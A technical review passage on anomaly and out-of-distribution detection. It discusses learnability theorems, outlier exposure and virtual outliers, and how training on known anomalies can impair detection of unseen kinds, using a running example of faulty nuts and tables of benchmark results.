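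If any combination of normal data and anomalies is possible, including those where the two overlap, no method can reliably find the best available detector. This holds whenever the available detectors aren't all equivalent. Suppose nuts with widths between 1 and 2 are sometimes good and sometimes faulty. If faults are very rare, the best detector accepts these widths, but if faults are common, it may have to reject them. The training data contain only good nuts and are the same in both cases, so no method can choose the best detector in both. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC, so a better choice of threshold wouldn't solve the problem.

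Ruling out overlap isn't enough either. Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable under three conditions:

- The detector comes from a family of limited capacity, such as neural networks of a fixed size.
- For every possible input, at least one detector in the family would flag it.
- There is no upper limit on the number of different inputs that a detector in the family can accept.

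For the standard networks studied, separation alone makes detection learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. The number of possible digital images is finite, but for 32 × 32-pixel colour images it has about 7,400 digits, so the guarantee is of little practical use.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, removed the limit on capacity and still found that separation wasn't enough. Any finite set of normal examples is consistent with infinitely many combinations of normal data and anomalies. A method that guards against all of them has to reject nearly everything it hasn't seen, including most normal data. The result still held when they dropped the demand for a common rate, which allowed some cases to need far more examples than others. If a share α of inputs is anomalous,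 no method can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) in every case. With 10% anomalies, that limit is 9%, only one percentage point below the error of a detector that accepts everything.

These theorems are about training without any anomalies. Fang and colleagues exclude auxiliary outliers because they consider access to them a strong assumption, so their results don't show that outlier exposure must fail. But the underlying difficulty remains when the plant adds oversized nuts to its training data, since many possible worlds contain the same good and oversized nuts and differ in everything else.

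### The reply that real anomalies are not arbitrary

A guarantee that covers every conceivable anomaly may be unnecessary. Garov and Chaudhuri reject the premise that anomalies can lie anywhere outside normal data, and ask which restrictions on anomalies would make detection learnable.

One sufficient restriction is a known gap between normal and anomalous examples. Suppose engineers know that every faulty nut differs in width from every good one by more than 0.5 mm. They can then accept any nut whose width is within 0.5 mm of a good nut in the training set. If the training set has good nuts at 10.0 and 10.3 mm, the detector accepts everything from 9.5 to 10.8 mm. It never accepts a faulty nut, whatever kinds of fault turn up later, and its false alarms decline as the training set covers more of the range of good widths. If the engineers also know a limit on how widely good nuts can vary,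 they can work out in advance how many examples they need.

Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection is also learnable without a gap between normal data and anomalies, if the two don't overlap and the density of either one changes smoothly. If the density of good nuts can't drop suddenly, it must already be low near any region that contains faults. A detector can then accept only the widths where good nuts are common and still reject few good ones. This partly answers the question of near anomalies, which Fang and colleagues had described as open.

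These guarantees become much weaker with many measurements. Dividing the range of each measurement into just two intervals gives about 1,000 combinations for ten measurements and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. The detector needs good examples in every combination that good nuts can occupy. The restrictions also have to hold for what the detector measures. A nut with a bad thread may be very different from a good one, but if the camera records only its outline, there is no gap between the two in the measurements.

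Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work in practice because real data and benchmarks happen to have helpful properties of this kind. That is plausible for benchmarks in which photographs are normal and house numbers are anomalous. The suggestion gives less reason to trust a detector on a fault that nobody has seen, because nobody can check whether that fault lies far from good nuts.

### The reply that more varied outliers help

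Yao, Han and colleagues, a different group from the developers of BGAD, offer a theoretical argument for variety. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) gives an upper bound on the error of a detector trained with auxiliary outliers. Most of its terms shrink with better training and more data. One, which they call the distribution shift error, does not:

$$\sup_{h\in H^*_{aux}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,|h(x)-h^*_{ood}(x)|\,\big]$$

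Training could produce any detector in H*_aux, the set of detectors that do as well as possible on the normal data and training outliers. The detector h*_ood does as well as possible on the data in use. The term is the largest average disagreement, over the data in use, between h*_ood and any detector in H*_aux.

Suppose the possible detectors include one that flags widths above 2 and one that flags widths above 2 or below −2. Both do equally well on good and oversized nuts, so training on those could produce either. Adding undersized nuts rules out the first detector, which improves the worst case. More oversized nuts would rule out neither, which is consistent with Hendrycks and colleagues' finding that the variety of outliers mattered more than their number.

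The proof by Yao and colleagues depends on the strong assumptions that normal data and anomalies never overlap and that the auxiliary outliers are a subset of the real anomalies. The more varied set must also contain the less varied one plus new kinds, so the theorem can't establish whether dogs or emojis make better outliers. It compares upper bounds on error rather than actual errors, and it shows only that the bound doesn't rise. If the added nuts are just wider than the old oversized ones, they don't rule out the detector that ignores undersized nuts, and the bound may stay the same.

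More importantly, the bound can fall even if the detector gets no better at catching unseen types. If future faults are split equally among oversized nuts, undersized nuts and bad threads, training on both wrong sizes could halve the share of faults missed and still leave every bad thread undetected. The proof drops the premise that none of the training data come from the future kinds, because it treats the outliers as a sample of part of the future anomalies. It doesn't show that these outliers help detect the rest.

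Because varied outliers are hard to collect, Yao and colleagues also propose blending pairs of existing outliers to make new ones. They report that their method reduced FPR95 by 24.4% on CIFAR-10 and 43.8% on CIFAR-100 compared with advanced existing methods. Their proof that blending helps assumes that the blends are also anomalies. This is reasonable for a dog blended with a kitchen, but blending nuts with widths of 4 and −4 gives a good nut with a width of 0, which the detector would learn to reject.

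### The reply that unlabelled data may contain the anomalies

In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) showed how to guarantee a detection rate without any labelled anomalies. They also reject the premise that the available data contain none of the future kinds, but in their case the anomalies are unrecognised in unlabelled data. Their example is a system that classifies insects in freshwater samples. Scientists have a clean set of known species and a new sample in which an unknown share of the insects belongs to other species, though they may be able to estimate that share from experience.

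The method trains an anomaly detector on the clean data and scores both sets. Let F_0(t) be the share of clean examples that score no higher than t, F_m(t) the same share for the unlabelled set, and α the share of anomalies in the unlabelled set. The unlabelled set is a mixture, so the share of anomalies that score no higher than t is

$$F_a(t)=\frac{F_m(t)-(1-\alpha)F_0(t)}{\alpha}$$

Suppose 10% of unlabelled nuts are faulty, and 95% of the clean nuts and 86% of the unlabelled nuts score at or below some threshold. Then F_a, the share of faulty nuts that score at or below it, is (0.86 − 0.9 × 0.95)/0.1 = 0.05. The threshold therefore catches 95% of the faulty nuts, although nobody has identified any of them.

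With finite data these shares are estimates, and dividing by a small α magnifies their errors. Liu and colleagues derive a formula for how many examples in each set are enough. For 95% confidence of catching at least 90% of anomalies, with half of the permitted misses reserved for estimation error, the formula gives about 315,000 examples per set if 10% of nuts are faulty, about 35 million if 1% are, and about 3.5 billion if 0.1% are. In their simulations, which used at most 10,000 examples per set, the method often fell short of its target when anomalies were rare or the sets were small.

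If the engineers don't know α, an upper limit on it is enough, provided that anomalies tend to score at least as high as normal data. Setting the limit too high lowers the threshold and causes more false alarms.

The guarantee covers detection but not false alarms. A detector that uses only outlines gives nuts with bad threads the same scores as good nuts, so a threshold that catches 95% of the nuts with bad threads would also flag about 95% of the good ones. The guarantee also requires future anomalies to come from the same distribution as those in the unlabelled set, although the proportion of anomalies may change. If a worn tool starts cutting bad threads next month, and the unlabelled set contained no nuts with bad threads, the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

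## How much training outliers must resemble the anomalies to come

Hendrycks and colleagues think outlier exposure works because the network learns general signs that an input is anomalous. A rival explanation is that exposure works only to the extent that the training outliers overlap the test anomalies, either because both contain the same kinds of thing or because the network represents them similarly.

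The two explanations lead to different advice for the nut factory. If networks learn general signs of an anomaly, training on web photographs might help the camera catch a bad thread. If training outliers help because they overlap with later anomalies, the engineers need outliers that look like bad threads, which they can't collect if nobody has thought of that fault.

### Exposure on small and large benchmarks

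Wang and colleagues make the most detailed case for overlap. Their comparison of scoring rules also tested different outlier sets. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with 300,000 tiny web images as outliers, then repeated the experiment with YFCC15M, a collection of 15 million web photographs. The table gives AUROC for softmax confidence. The last row averages four open-set tests, in which a network learned some classes and had to reject others from the same dataset or a similar one.

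| Anomalies | No outliers | Tiny web images | YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 93.7% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Textures | 91.4% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| Scenes from Places365 | 90.8% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| Resized scenes from LSUN | 94.9% | 98.5% | 94.4% |
| Average of six outside datasets | 93.4% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| Average of four open-set tests | 88.9% | 93.2% | 87.5% |

Exposure to the tiny images left little room for improvement on the outside datasets. But Wang and colleagues found that outlier exposure usually made detection worse on larger images. They trained bigger networks on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and on bird species, car models and aircraft types. They used either YFCC15M or the scene photographs in Places as outliers, and scored inputs by the maximum logit.

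| Anomalies | No outliers | Places | YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown ImageNet classes, easier | 80.3% | 82.4% | 79.4% |
| Unknown ImageNet classes, harder | 75.1% | 75.6% | 72.6% |
| Unknown birds, easier | 88.3% | 79.2% | 75.2% |
| Unknown aircraft, harder | 82.6% | 79.2% | 66.6% |
| Corrupted images of known classes | 67.9% | 61.8% | 64.1% |
| Overall average, as published | 82.7% | 78.9% | 71.5% |

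The published average for YFCC15M appears to be a mistake, because the ten scores behind it average 74.0%. The overall averages also include two tests in which the "anomalies" are corrupted photographs or artistic pictures of known classes, which many users would want a classifier to accept. Without those two tests, outlier exposure still lowered the average, from 84.1% with no outliers to 81.0% with Places and 74.2% with YFCC15M.

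### Measuring the overlap

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the networks' features. They first plotted each image's largest activation in the last layer, separately for normal data, training outliers and test anomalies. On the small benchmarks, the curve for the tiny web images was close to that for the anomalies. On the large benchmarks, the outliers and anomalies were less alike.

They then searched the combined normal data and training outliers for the images most similar to individual test anomalies. The closest matches were training outliers on the small benchmarks, but not consistently on the large ones.

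Finally, they measured the distance between whole datasets. For each of the N test anomalies, they found the K nearest training outliers and averaged the distances:

$$\text{Dist}=\frac{1}{KN}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}d(z_i,z_{ik})$$

Here z_i is the feature vector of anomaly i, scaled to length one, and z_ik is that of its k-th nearest outlier. Suppose K is 2 and there are two anomalies. If the first is 0.3 and 0.5 from its nearest outliers and the second is 0.7 and 0.9 from its nearest outliers, the distance between the datasets is 0.6. Detectors did worse on both the small and large benchmarks when this distance was greater. A second measure, which estimates how easily a learned comparison can tell the two datasets apart, showed the same pattern.

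### Other explanations for the same results

The overlap explanation fits these results, but the analysis doesn't rule out others. The search for similar images used networks that had already been trained with exposure. Exposure trains a network to respond to all outliers in much the same way, so any anomaly it has learned to reject may end up near the outliers in its feature space. The anomaly would then look similar to the outliers because the detector catches it, even if the detector catches it for some reason other than overlap.

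The distance plots also show AUROC after exposure, not the improvement from exposure. Some anomalies close to the web images may be easy for any detector, even without exposure. A better test would check whether exposure improves AUROC most for the anomalies closest to the outliers.

Wang and colleagues' own supplementary results show that overlap can't be the whole explanation. With CIFAR-100 as normal data, they kept the tiny web images as outliers and the same six outside datasets as anomalies. Average AUROC rose by only 0.9 points, from 78.7% to 79.6%, compared with 5.2 points on CIFAR-10. House numbers still improved from 83.6% to 93.9%, but resized LSUN scenes fell from 79.6% to 73.1%. (Hendrycks and colleagues had found a much larger gain on CIFAR-100, with a bigger pool of tiny images and partly different anomalies.)

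The outliers and anomalies were the same in both experiments, so something about the normal data or the training must account for the smaller gain. Overlap could still explain it if overlap depends on the features each network learns, since these differ between networks. But engineers could then measure overlap only after training, too late to help them choose outliers.

Training settings also affect detection. Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 detector, trained with the tiny images as outliers, had an AUROC of 98.6% using the maximum logit. The AUROC was 88.0% with the settings from outlier exposure's official code, below the 94.4% of their classifier trained without outliers.

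Another possible explanation is that the tiny images share their style with the normal data as well as with many of the anomalies. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of detection methods, notes that both CIFAR datasets are subsets of the same collection of tiny web images. A network therefore can't separate these outliers from CIFAR-10 by sharpness or colour, so it has to use what the pictures show. It may be able to separate YFCC15M photographs that way, which would explain why they helped with house numbers but not in the open-set tests. If so, the outliers have to resemble the normal data rather than the anomalies. That would help the nut factory, because engineers can photograph odd objects on the grey belt without knowing what the next fault will look like.

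The failure on large datasets may also have a simpler cause. Many web photographs show dogs, cars and chairs, which are normal data for an ImageNet classifier. Unless someone removes these photographs, exposure trains the classifier to give low-confidence predictions for objects it should recognize. That could reduce AUROC even if other photographs in the collection closely resembled the anomalies.

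Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and text, with YFCC15M as outliers. They used about two dozen datasets in turn as normal data and found no clear relation between distance and detection. They suspect the reason is that CLIP had already trained on the YFCC15M photographs and that pushing them away damaged what it had learned.

### Near and far anomalies in OpenOOD v1.5

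Zhang and colleagues took more care to keep the training outliers separate from the test anomalies. In the first version of OpenOOD, some outlier classes also appeared among the test anomalies, which turned the task into ordinary classification. For version 1.5, they chose outliers from 597 ImageNet classes that are in neither CIFAR nor any test set. For ImageNet-200, which uses 200 ImageNet classes as normal data, the outliers were the other 800 classes. The table gives the AUROC of softmax confidence before and after outlier exposure.

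| Normal data | Near, before | Near, after | Far, before | Far, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 94.8% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 88.3% | 77.8% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% | 84.8% | 90.1% | 89.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that outlier data help mainly when the test anomalies resemble the training outliers. On CIFAR-100, training with outliers beat every other method on near anomalies. One of the two near test sets was Tiny ImageNet, whose pictures come from the same source as the outliers. On far anomalies such as digits and textures, several methods that used no outlier data did better. One of them, which trains the network to recognise how far an image has been rotated, reached 88.4%.

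But the comparison with other methods is useful for choosing a detector, not for judging whether exposure transfers. With exposure, the same score's AUROC on far anomalies rose by 5.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.7 points on CIFAR-100. Digits and textures look little like photographs of objects, so the overlap explanation doesn't obviously predict either gain. The small loss on ImageNet-200 does agree with Wang and colleagues' finding that the benefit disappears on larger datasets.

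Three other methods in the benchmark used the same outliers for training. On near anomalies for CIFAR-100, they scored 77.1%, 78.0% and 81.0%, compared with 88.3% for outlier exposure and 80.3% for the classifier without outliers. Training on outliers that resemble the anomalies is evidently not enough if the method uses them badly.

### Normal classes in the test sets

Many older results are less reliable because the test anomalies included normal objects. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, 2023) reports that in some popular test sets for ImageNet classifiers, more than half of the images contain objects from known classes. If half of the supposed anomalies were really normal, a perfect detector would rank the true anomalies correctly and the mislabeled ones at chance, so its AUROC would be 75%.

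This contamination could also favour detectors trained on uncleaned web photographs. Such a detector may have learned to reject dogs, and those rejections count as correct in a test that labels dogs as anomalies.

The study introduced a replacement, NINCO, whose makers checked every image for known classes. Zhang and colleagues include its 5,879 images in their near anomalies for ImageNet. For CIFAR, they use versions of Tiny ImageNet and Places365 with 1,203 and 1,305 overlapping images removed, respectively.

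### Mined, shifted and virtual outliers

If coverage is the problem, researchers can try to get more of it from the data they have. Wang and colleagues describe four methods that start from a collection of real outliers:

- ATOM searches the collection for the most informative outliers and trains on altered versions of them, mainly to resist deliberate attacks.
- POEM uses posterior sampling, which chooses outliers according to what the detector is still uncertain about, to refine the boundary between normal data and outliers.
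- DAL trains on the worst outliers within a Wasserstein ball, which is the set of all distributions that can result from moving the original outliers by no more than a fixed average distance.
- DOE perturbs the features to find shifted outliers on which the detector does worst compared with how well it could do.

If a nut gauge is trained on outliers with widths around 4, a worst-case method might also prepare it for widths of 3. The method would prepare it for −4 only if the engineers allowed shifts so large that the shifted outliers also covered the good nuts.

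Virtual outliers are generated, so they don't have to be collected. VOS fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each known class and samples outliers from its low-probability regions. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this made almost no difference to the detection of near anomalies. VOS scored 87.7% on CIFAR-10, 80.9% on CIFAR-100 and 82.5% on ImageNet-200, compared with 87.6%, 80.9% and 82.5% for the energy score on an ordinary classifier.

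### Making virtual outliers step by step

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), a different group, present a newer method in *BootOOD*. They assume that near anomalies lie between the known classes, and they make virtual outliers there by blending features:

1. Train an ordinary classifier well past the point where it makes no mistakes on its training data. The features of each class then gather tightly around their mean, and the class means lie at about the same distance from the overall centre. Researchers call this pattern neural collapse.
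2. Keep running averages of the centre and of the typical distance of normal features from it, which is the reference radius.
3. Take features h_i and h_j from two images of different classes, draw a random λ between 0 and 1, and blend them into λh_i + (1 − λ)h_j.
4. Choose one of several target radii, all shorter than the reference radius. Penalise the blend for lying at any other distance from the centre, and train a small extra layer to identify which target applies.
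5. Add a penalty if the blend points in the direction of any known class, and continue training the classifier on normal images as usual.
6. After training, discard the extra layer and score new inputs with a standard method such as softmax confidence.

Blends start out closer to the centre than normal features. If C classes are evenly spread and each class mean lies at distance m from the centre, a blend of two means lies at

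$$m\sqrt{1-2\lambda(1-\lambda)\Big(1+\frac{1}{C-1}\Big)}$$

With three types of nut, an equal blend of hexagonal and square nuts (λ = 0.5) lies at 0.5m. A blend with λ = 0.9 lies at 0.85m because it is mostly one type.

BootOOD's AUROC on near anomalies was 92.4% on CIFAR-10, 83.1% on CIFAR-100 and 84.2% on ImageNet-200, which is 4.4, 2.8 and 0.8 points higher than the plain classifiers in OpenOOD. Its developers claim that it beats methods that use real outliers on CIFAR-100, but Zhang and colleagues report 88.3% for outlier exposure on that benchmark. Training with real outliers also did better on CIFAR-10, with 94.8%, and about the same on ImageNet-200, with 84.8%.

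The results also cast doubt on the proposed mechanism. BootOOD trains virtual outliers to have shorter features, so feature length should be a good anomaly score. It was the best of five scores on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 its AUROC was 43.1%, worse than guessing. The published figures use the best score for each dataset. The developers say they chose that score using normal validation data, but normal data alone can't show which score detects anomalies best.

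Blending also can't help with faults that the classifier's features ignore, such as a bad thread.

### Painted obstacles on real streets

The closest thing to a direct test of overlap is a driving study, *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted a detector to find objects on the road that belong to none of its known classes. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and got 90 classes, including animals and household items. They then used the image generator Stable Diffusion to paint these objects into street photographs, either on empty road or in place of a car or pedestrian.

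The generator sometimes painted another car instead of the requested object, so a second model checked each picture, corrected the outline of the object and removed failures. Ilyas and colleagues fine-tuned detectors on the remaining pictures, with all the painted objects in one additional class, and tested them on photographs of real obstacles.

The researchers measured average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, raises fewer false alarms and outlines the objects accurately. Of the 90 painted classes, 20 also occurred in the test photographs. The researchers retrained the detector without those 20 classes, and separately without 20 classes that did not occur in the tests.

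| Painted classes in training | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| All 90 | 48.7% | 26.0% | 32.0% |
| Without 20 that occur in the tests | 47.2% | 25.8% | 30.5% |
| Without 20 that do not | 48.3% | 25.9% | 31.5% |

Both reduced sets have 70 classes and almost the same number of painted objects, so the difference in their results comes mainly from overlap with the test classes. That difference is at most 1.1 points, while painted objects as a whole added 24 to 37 points. With a second detector, removing the classes that don't occur in the tests hurt performance slightly more than removing those that do. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that performance falls because the painted objects are less varied, not because concepts are missing.

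This is good evidence that a detector doesn't need to train on the same classes of object it will later have to detect. It is weaker evidence on whether the training objects must resemble future anomalies more broadly, because the remaining 70 classes still included objects much like the missing ones, and all of them appeared on or beside a road, as the real obstacles did. The detectors had also learned many everyday objects in earlier training.

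Virtual outliers did much worse here. On RoadObstacle, the detector trained with painted objects found 85.2% of the obstacles, an ordinary detector found 25.5%, and VOS found 2.9%. VOS only changes how a detector classifies objects it has already located, so it can't recover the ones the detector misses.

### Apple leaves and a small outlier set

Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, found strong transfer from only 1,600 outlier images. The normal data were photographs of apple leaves, either healthy or with one of four diseases. The outliers came from ImageNet-O, a set of pictures chosen because ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel them. The table gives AUROC on three test sets not used in training.

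| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, no outliers | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Outlier exposure | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Fine-tuning with the energy loss | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Separate class for outliers | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The separate outlier class, outlier exposure and the energy loss all used the same 1,600 images, and none of them trained on the test sets. The near-perfect result of the separate outlier class is therefore evidence of transfer, although Shah treats it as an approximate upper bound because the method uses labelled outliers. The result agrees with Liznerski and colleagues' finding that simple binary classifiers work well on natural photographs.

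The task may have been easy, though, because apple leaves look rather alike, and a network could reject cars, textures and flowers just by learning to recognise apple leaves. A leaf with a sixth disease would be a much nearer anomaly, and testing on one would better indicate how well the nut camera would detect a bad thread. The study also used only one outlier set, so it can't separate the effects of resemblance and variety.

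### An experiment that could decide the question

Given these studies, training outliers probably don't need to belong to the same classes as the anomalies. The studies don't show how much a broader resemblance matters, because none of them varies it while keeping everything else the same. For example, YFCC15M differs from the tiny web images in style and size as well as in how closely it resembles the anomalies.

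An experiment could settle the question by varying the overlap between training and test anomalies while holding the diversity of the training anomalies fixed. The nut factory could prepare two sets of artificial faults, one with many kinds of surface mark and the other with many kinds of wrong shape. Both sets would need the same number of kinds, the same number of images and the same grey belt. Their faults would also need a similar spread and a similar distance from good nuts, as measured by a network trained on neither set. The engineers would train one detector on each set, then test both on new kinds of surface mark and new kinds of wrong shape. They would record each detector's improvement over one trained without faults, to avoid mistaking an easy test set for successful transfer.

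If exposure works by teaching general signs of a fault, each detector should improve about as much on the other detector's type of fault as on new examples of its own, whether it was trained on surface marks or wrong shapes. If it works because the training outliers overlap with the test faults, each detector should improve mainly on faults like those in its training set. Repeating the test with mixtures of the two sets would show how quickly the benefit declines as the resemblance decreases. If the benefit fell to zero, training on outliers would help the factory catch only faults similar to those its engineers had already thought of.

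## When training on known anomalies makes others harder to detect

Training on known anomalies can also make a detector worse at finding other kinds. A detector trained on good and scratched nuts may miss bad threads that it would have caught if trained on good nuts alone. Ye and colleagues tested for this directly in 2021 and found large losses on some types of anomaly and large gains on others.

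### Relative scoring bias

To measure such harm, Ye and colleagues compare a detector trained with known anomalies to a similar one trained on normal data only. They set each detector's threshold so that both raise false alarms on the same share of normal data, then compare recall on one type of anomaly at a time. The difference is the relative scoring bias:

$$\xi(s,s')=\text{TPR}(s',\tau')-\text{TPR}(s,\tau)$$

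TPR is the true positive rate, or recall. The score s and threshold τ belong to the detector trained only on normal data, and s′ and τ′ belong to the one also trained on known anomalies. A negative value means that training on the known anomalies made this type harder to detect.

If scores follow normal distributions, the bias has a simple formula. Let good nuts have a mean score of μ₀ and a standard deviation of σ₀, and let nuts with bad threads have μₐ and σₐ. With a false positive rate of 5%, the threshold is μ₀ + 1.645σ₀, and recall is

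$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_0+1.645\,\sigma_0-\mu_a}{\sigma_a}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose that before the engineers add scratched nuts, good nuts have a mean score of 0 and nuts with bad threads have a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Recall on bad threads is then 64%. If training on scratches lowers the mean score of bad threads to 1, recall falls to 26%, a relative scoring bias of −38 points.

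Recall on bad threads can also fall when their scores don't change. If training doubles the spread of scores among good nuts, the threshold has to rise from 1.645 to 3.29 to keep false alarms at 5%, and recall on bad threads drops to 10%. An engineer who looked only at the scores of faulty nuts would miss the drop.

Ye and colleagues also prove how many validation examples are enough to estimate the bias, but their guarantee is very conservative. To get within 5 points with 95% confidence when a tenth of the examples are anomalies, one term of their formula requires about 5 million examples. In their simulations, the estimates settled as the number of normal validation examples grew from 100 to 10,000. A harder problem for the plant is that nobody can calculate the bias for a fault that has never occurred, because the estimate requires labelled examples of that fault.

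### One known type, with the others tested separately

The experiments used six detectors. Deep SVDD and an autoencoder, which gives high scores to inputs it reconstructs badly, were trained only on normal data. The other four were also trained on known anomalies. Deep SAD and the hypersphere classifier extend Deep SVDD, and the supervised autoencoder and the autoencoding binary classifier extend the autoencoder.

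For each of three datasets, Ye and colleagues chose one class as normal and another as the known anomaly. They tested the remaining classes one by one, with thresholds set for 5% false alarms, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

The first dataset was Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. Tops were the normal class, and the detectors trained on 6,000 of them. The 600 known anomalies were all shirts, all sneakers, or half of each. Shirts look much like tops, unlike sneakers. The first column of figures in the table gives recall for Deep SVDD, and the other columns give recall for Deep SAD.

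| Anomalies in the test | Normal data only | Shirts known | Sneakers known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirts | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullovers | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coats | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dresses | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bags | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boots | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandals | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneakers | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

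Training on shirts helped Deep SAD detect pullovers and coats, which were not in its training data. But it also made boots hard to detect, although Deep SVDD had detected them nine times out of ten. These gains and losses don't show in the average recall over the eight types absent from training, which only rose from 38% to 40%.

Training Deep SAD on sneakers as known anomalies did almost no harm and greatly improved its recall on other footwear and on bags. It did not help it detect pullovers, coats and dresses, the anomalies closest to tops.

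The second dataset contains recordings of a mobile phone network's radio spectrum during normal use and four kinds of attack. Two are narrowband attacks that use different signals, and two are wideband attacks, one with something blocking the transmission and one without. One narrowband attack is fairly close to normal use, and the unblocked wideband attack is far from it. The table again compares Deep SVDD with Deep SAD.

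| Misuse in the test | Normal data only | First narrowband attack known | Unblocked wideband attack known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowband, first signal | 3% | 99% | 6% |
| Narrowband, second signal | 2% | 93% | 3% |
| Wideband, blocked | 99% | 38% | 100% |
| Wideband, unblocked | 99% | 50% | 100% |

When the training data included the first narrowband attack, recall on wideband attacks fell by 61 points in one case and 49 in the other. (Ye and colleagues describe both as drops of over 50%.) The three other detectors that used known anomalies lost between about 35 and 56 points of recall on the same attacks.

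Training on the known attack raised mean recall over all four kinds of misuse from 51% to 70%, but lowered it from 67% to 60% over the three kinds that were absent from training. An operator's conclusion about whether the training helped or hurt would therefore depend on whether the test included the known attack.

The operator could avoid most of the loss by running both detectors and raising an alarm if either one flags a recording. Recall would then be at least 93% on every kind of misuse, but the false alarm rate could rise from 5% to as much as 10%. A plant that can inspect the extra nuts has a strong reason to keep the normal-only detector after adding one trained on scratches.

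The third dataset consisted of satellite measurements of soil, with very damp grey soil treated as normal. Training on damp grey soil as a known anomaly raised Deep SAD's recall on ordinary grey soil from 45% to 92%, but lowered its recall on soil with vegetation stubble from 40% to 19%. Training on red soil, which is further from normal, raised recall on every type of anomaly. The autoencoders' recall changed much less, but they had caught almost none of the red or grey soil to begin with.

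### Why anomalies close to normal data do more damage

Ye and colleagues suggest that training on known anomalies close to normal data changes the scoring function substantially, which affects other types of anomaly unevenly. This fits Deep SAD's loss, which penalises a known anomaly most when it lies near the centre of the normal data. The normal-only detector caught 55% of sneakers, so many already lay well away from the centre and training on them required little change. It caught only 9% of shirts, so the network had to reorganise its features to move them away from the centre.

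The experiments don't show how this reorganisation affected the boots. The network may have come to rely on collars and sleeves and ignore features that had made boots stand out. The density-ratio argument suggests that recall can also fall if a detector learns only which direction leads from tops to shirts. It may then treat anything in the opposite direction as especially normal, as happened with the undersized nuts.

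How much recall fell also depended on the detector. With shirts as the known anomaly, recall on boots fell from 92% to 29% for Deep SAD, but only from 98% to 90% for the supervised autoencoder. This may be because an autoencoder trained to reconstruct tops still reconstructs boots poorly, whatever it learns about shirts, so they remain easy to detect. On trousers, though, the supervised autoencoder did just as badly as Deep SAD, with its recall falling from 59% to 7%.

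A gentler loss function might do less harm, as it did in the tests of BGAD. But those results were averages over the unseen faults, so they could hide worse detection of particular faults, as the same kind of average did for boots.

Similarity to the known type predicts the losses only roughly. Ye and colleagues measured similarity by comparing pixels. After training on shirts, Deep SAD lost 25 points on trousers and only 4 on sandals, even though sandals are less similar to shirts by this measure. Engineers therefore couldn't use pixel distance to predict which faults their detector would stop catching.

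### A detector trained only on blue anomalies

*Reimagining Anomalies* by Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024) reports a simpler case, in which the detector's mistake is easier to see. They coloured handwritten digits in seven colours and defined an image as normal if the digit was red or was a one. A green seven is therefore an anomaly, but changing either its colour to red or the digit to a one would make it normal.

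They trained one binary classifier on normal images and coloured letters, which served as auxiliary outliers, and it reached an AUROC of 98% on the real anomalies. They trained another on normal images and only the blue real anomalies, and it reached 75%. A rule such as "blue, and not a one" would separate the second classifier's training data perfectly but miss every green seven, even though its examples were in one sense better, since they came from the set of anomalies it had to detect.

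To see what each classifier had learned, Liznerski and colleagues trained a generator to change anomalies as little as possible while getting the classifier to label them normal. For the classifier trained on letters, the generator made anomalies red or turned them into ones, either of which correctly makes them normal. For the classifier trained on blue anomalies, it made roughly sensible changes to a blue zero, but not to a cyan five or a yellow eight. This classifier probably hadn't learned what made those two digits anomalous, so a change could get them labeled normal without making them normal.

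The paper calls this bias previously unreported, although Ye and colleagues had described a very similar problem three years earlier. It also doesn't establish that the blue anomalies did harm, because that requires a comparison with a detector trained on normal data alone. Deep SVDD, which is trained that way, averaged 77% over the paper's seven tests with coloured digits. That is close to the 75% scored with the blue anomalies, so they may simply have been of little use. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the two training sets differed in shape as well as colour.

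### Whether variety explains the difference

The known anomalies closest to normal data did the most damage in Ye and colleagues' tests, but in outlier exposure, closeness seems to help. Hendrycks and colleagues got a stronger text detector when they made their outliers look more like normal text, and giving more weight to difficult images helped with the hardest anomalies. The most obvious difference is that outlier exposure uses many kinds of outliers, whereas Ye and colleagues mostly used one kind.

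Their mixed training set provides a small test of this explanation. Replacing half the shirts with sneakers raised Deep SAD's recall on boots from 29% to 95%, and on sandals from 26% to 92%, while the gains on pullovers and coats remained. Deep SAD caught all the sneakers in the test even when sneakers made up only a tenth of the known anomalies.

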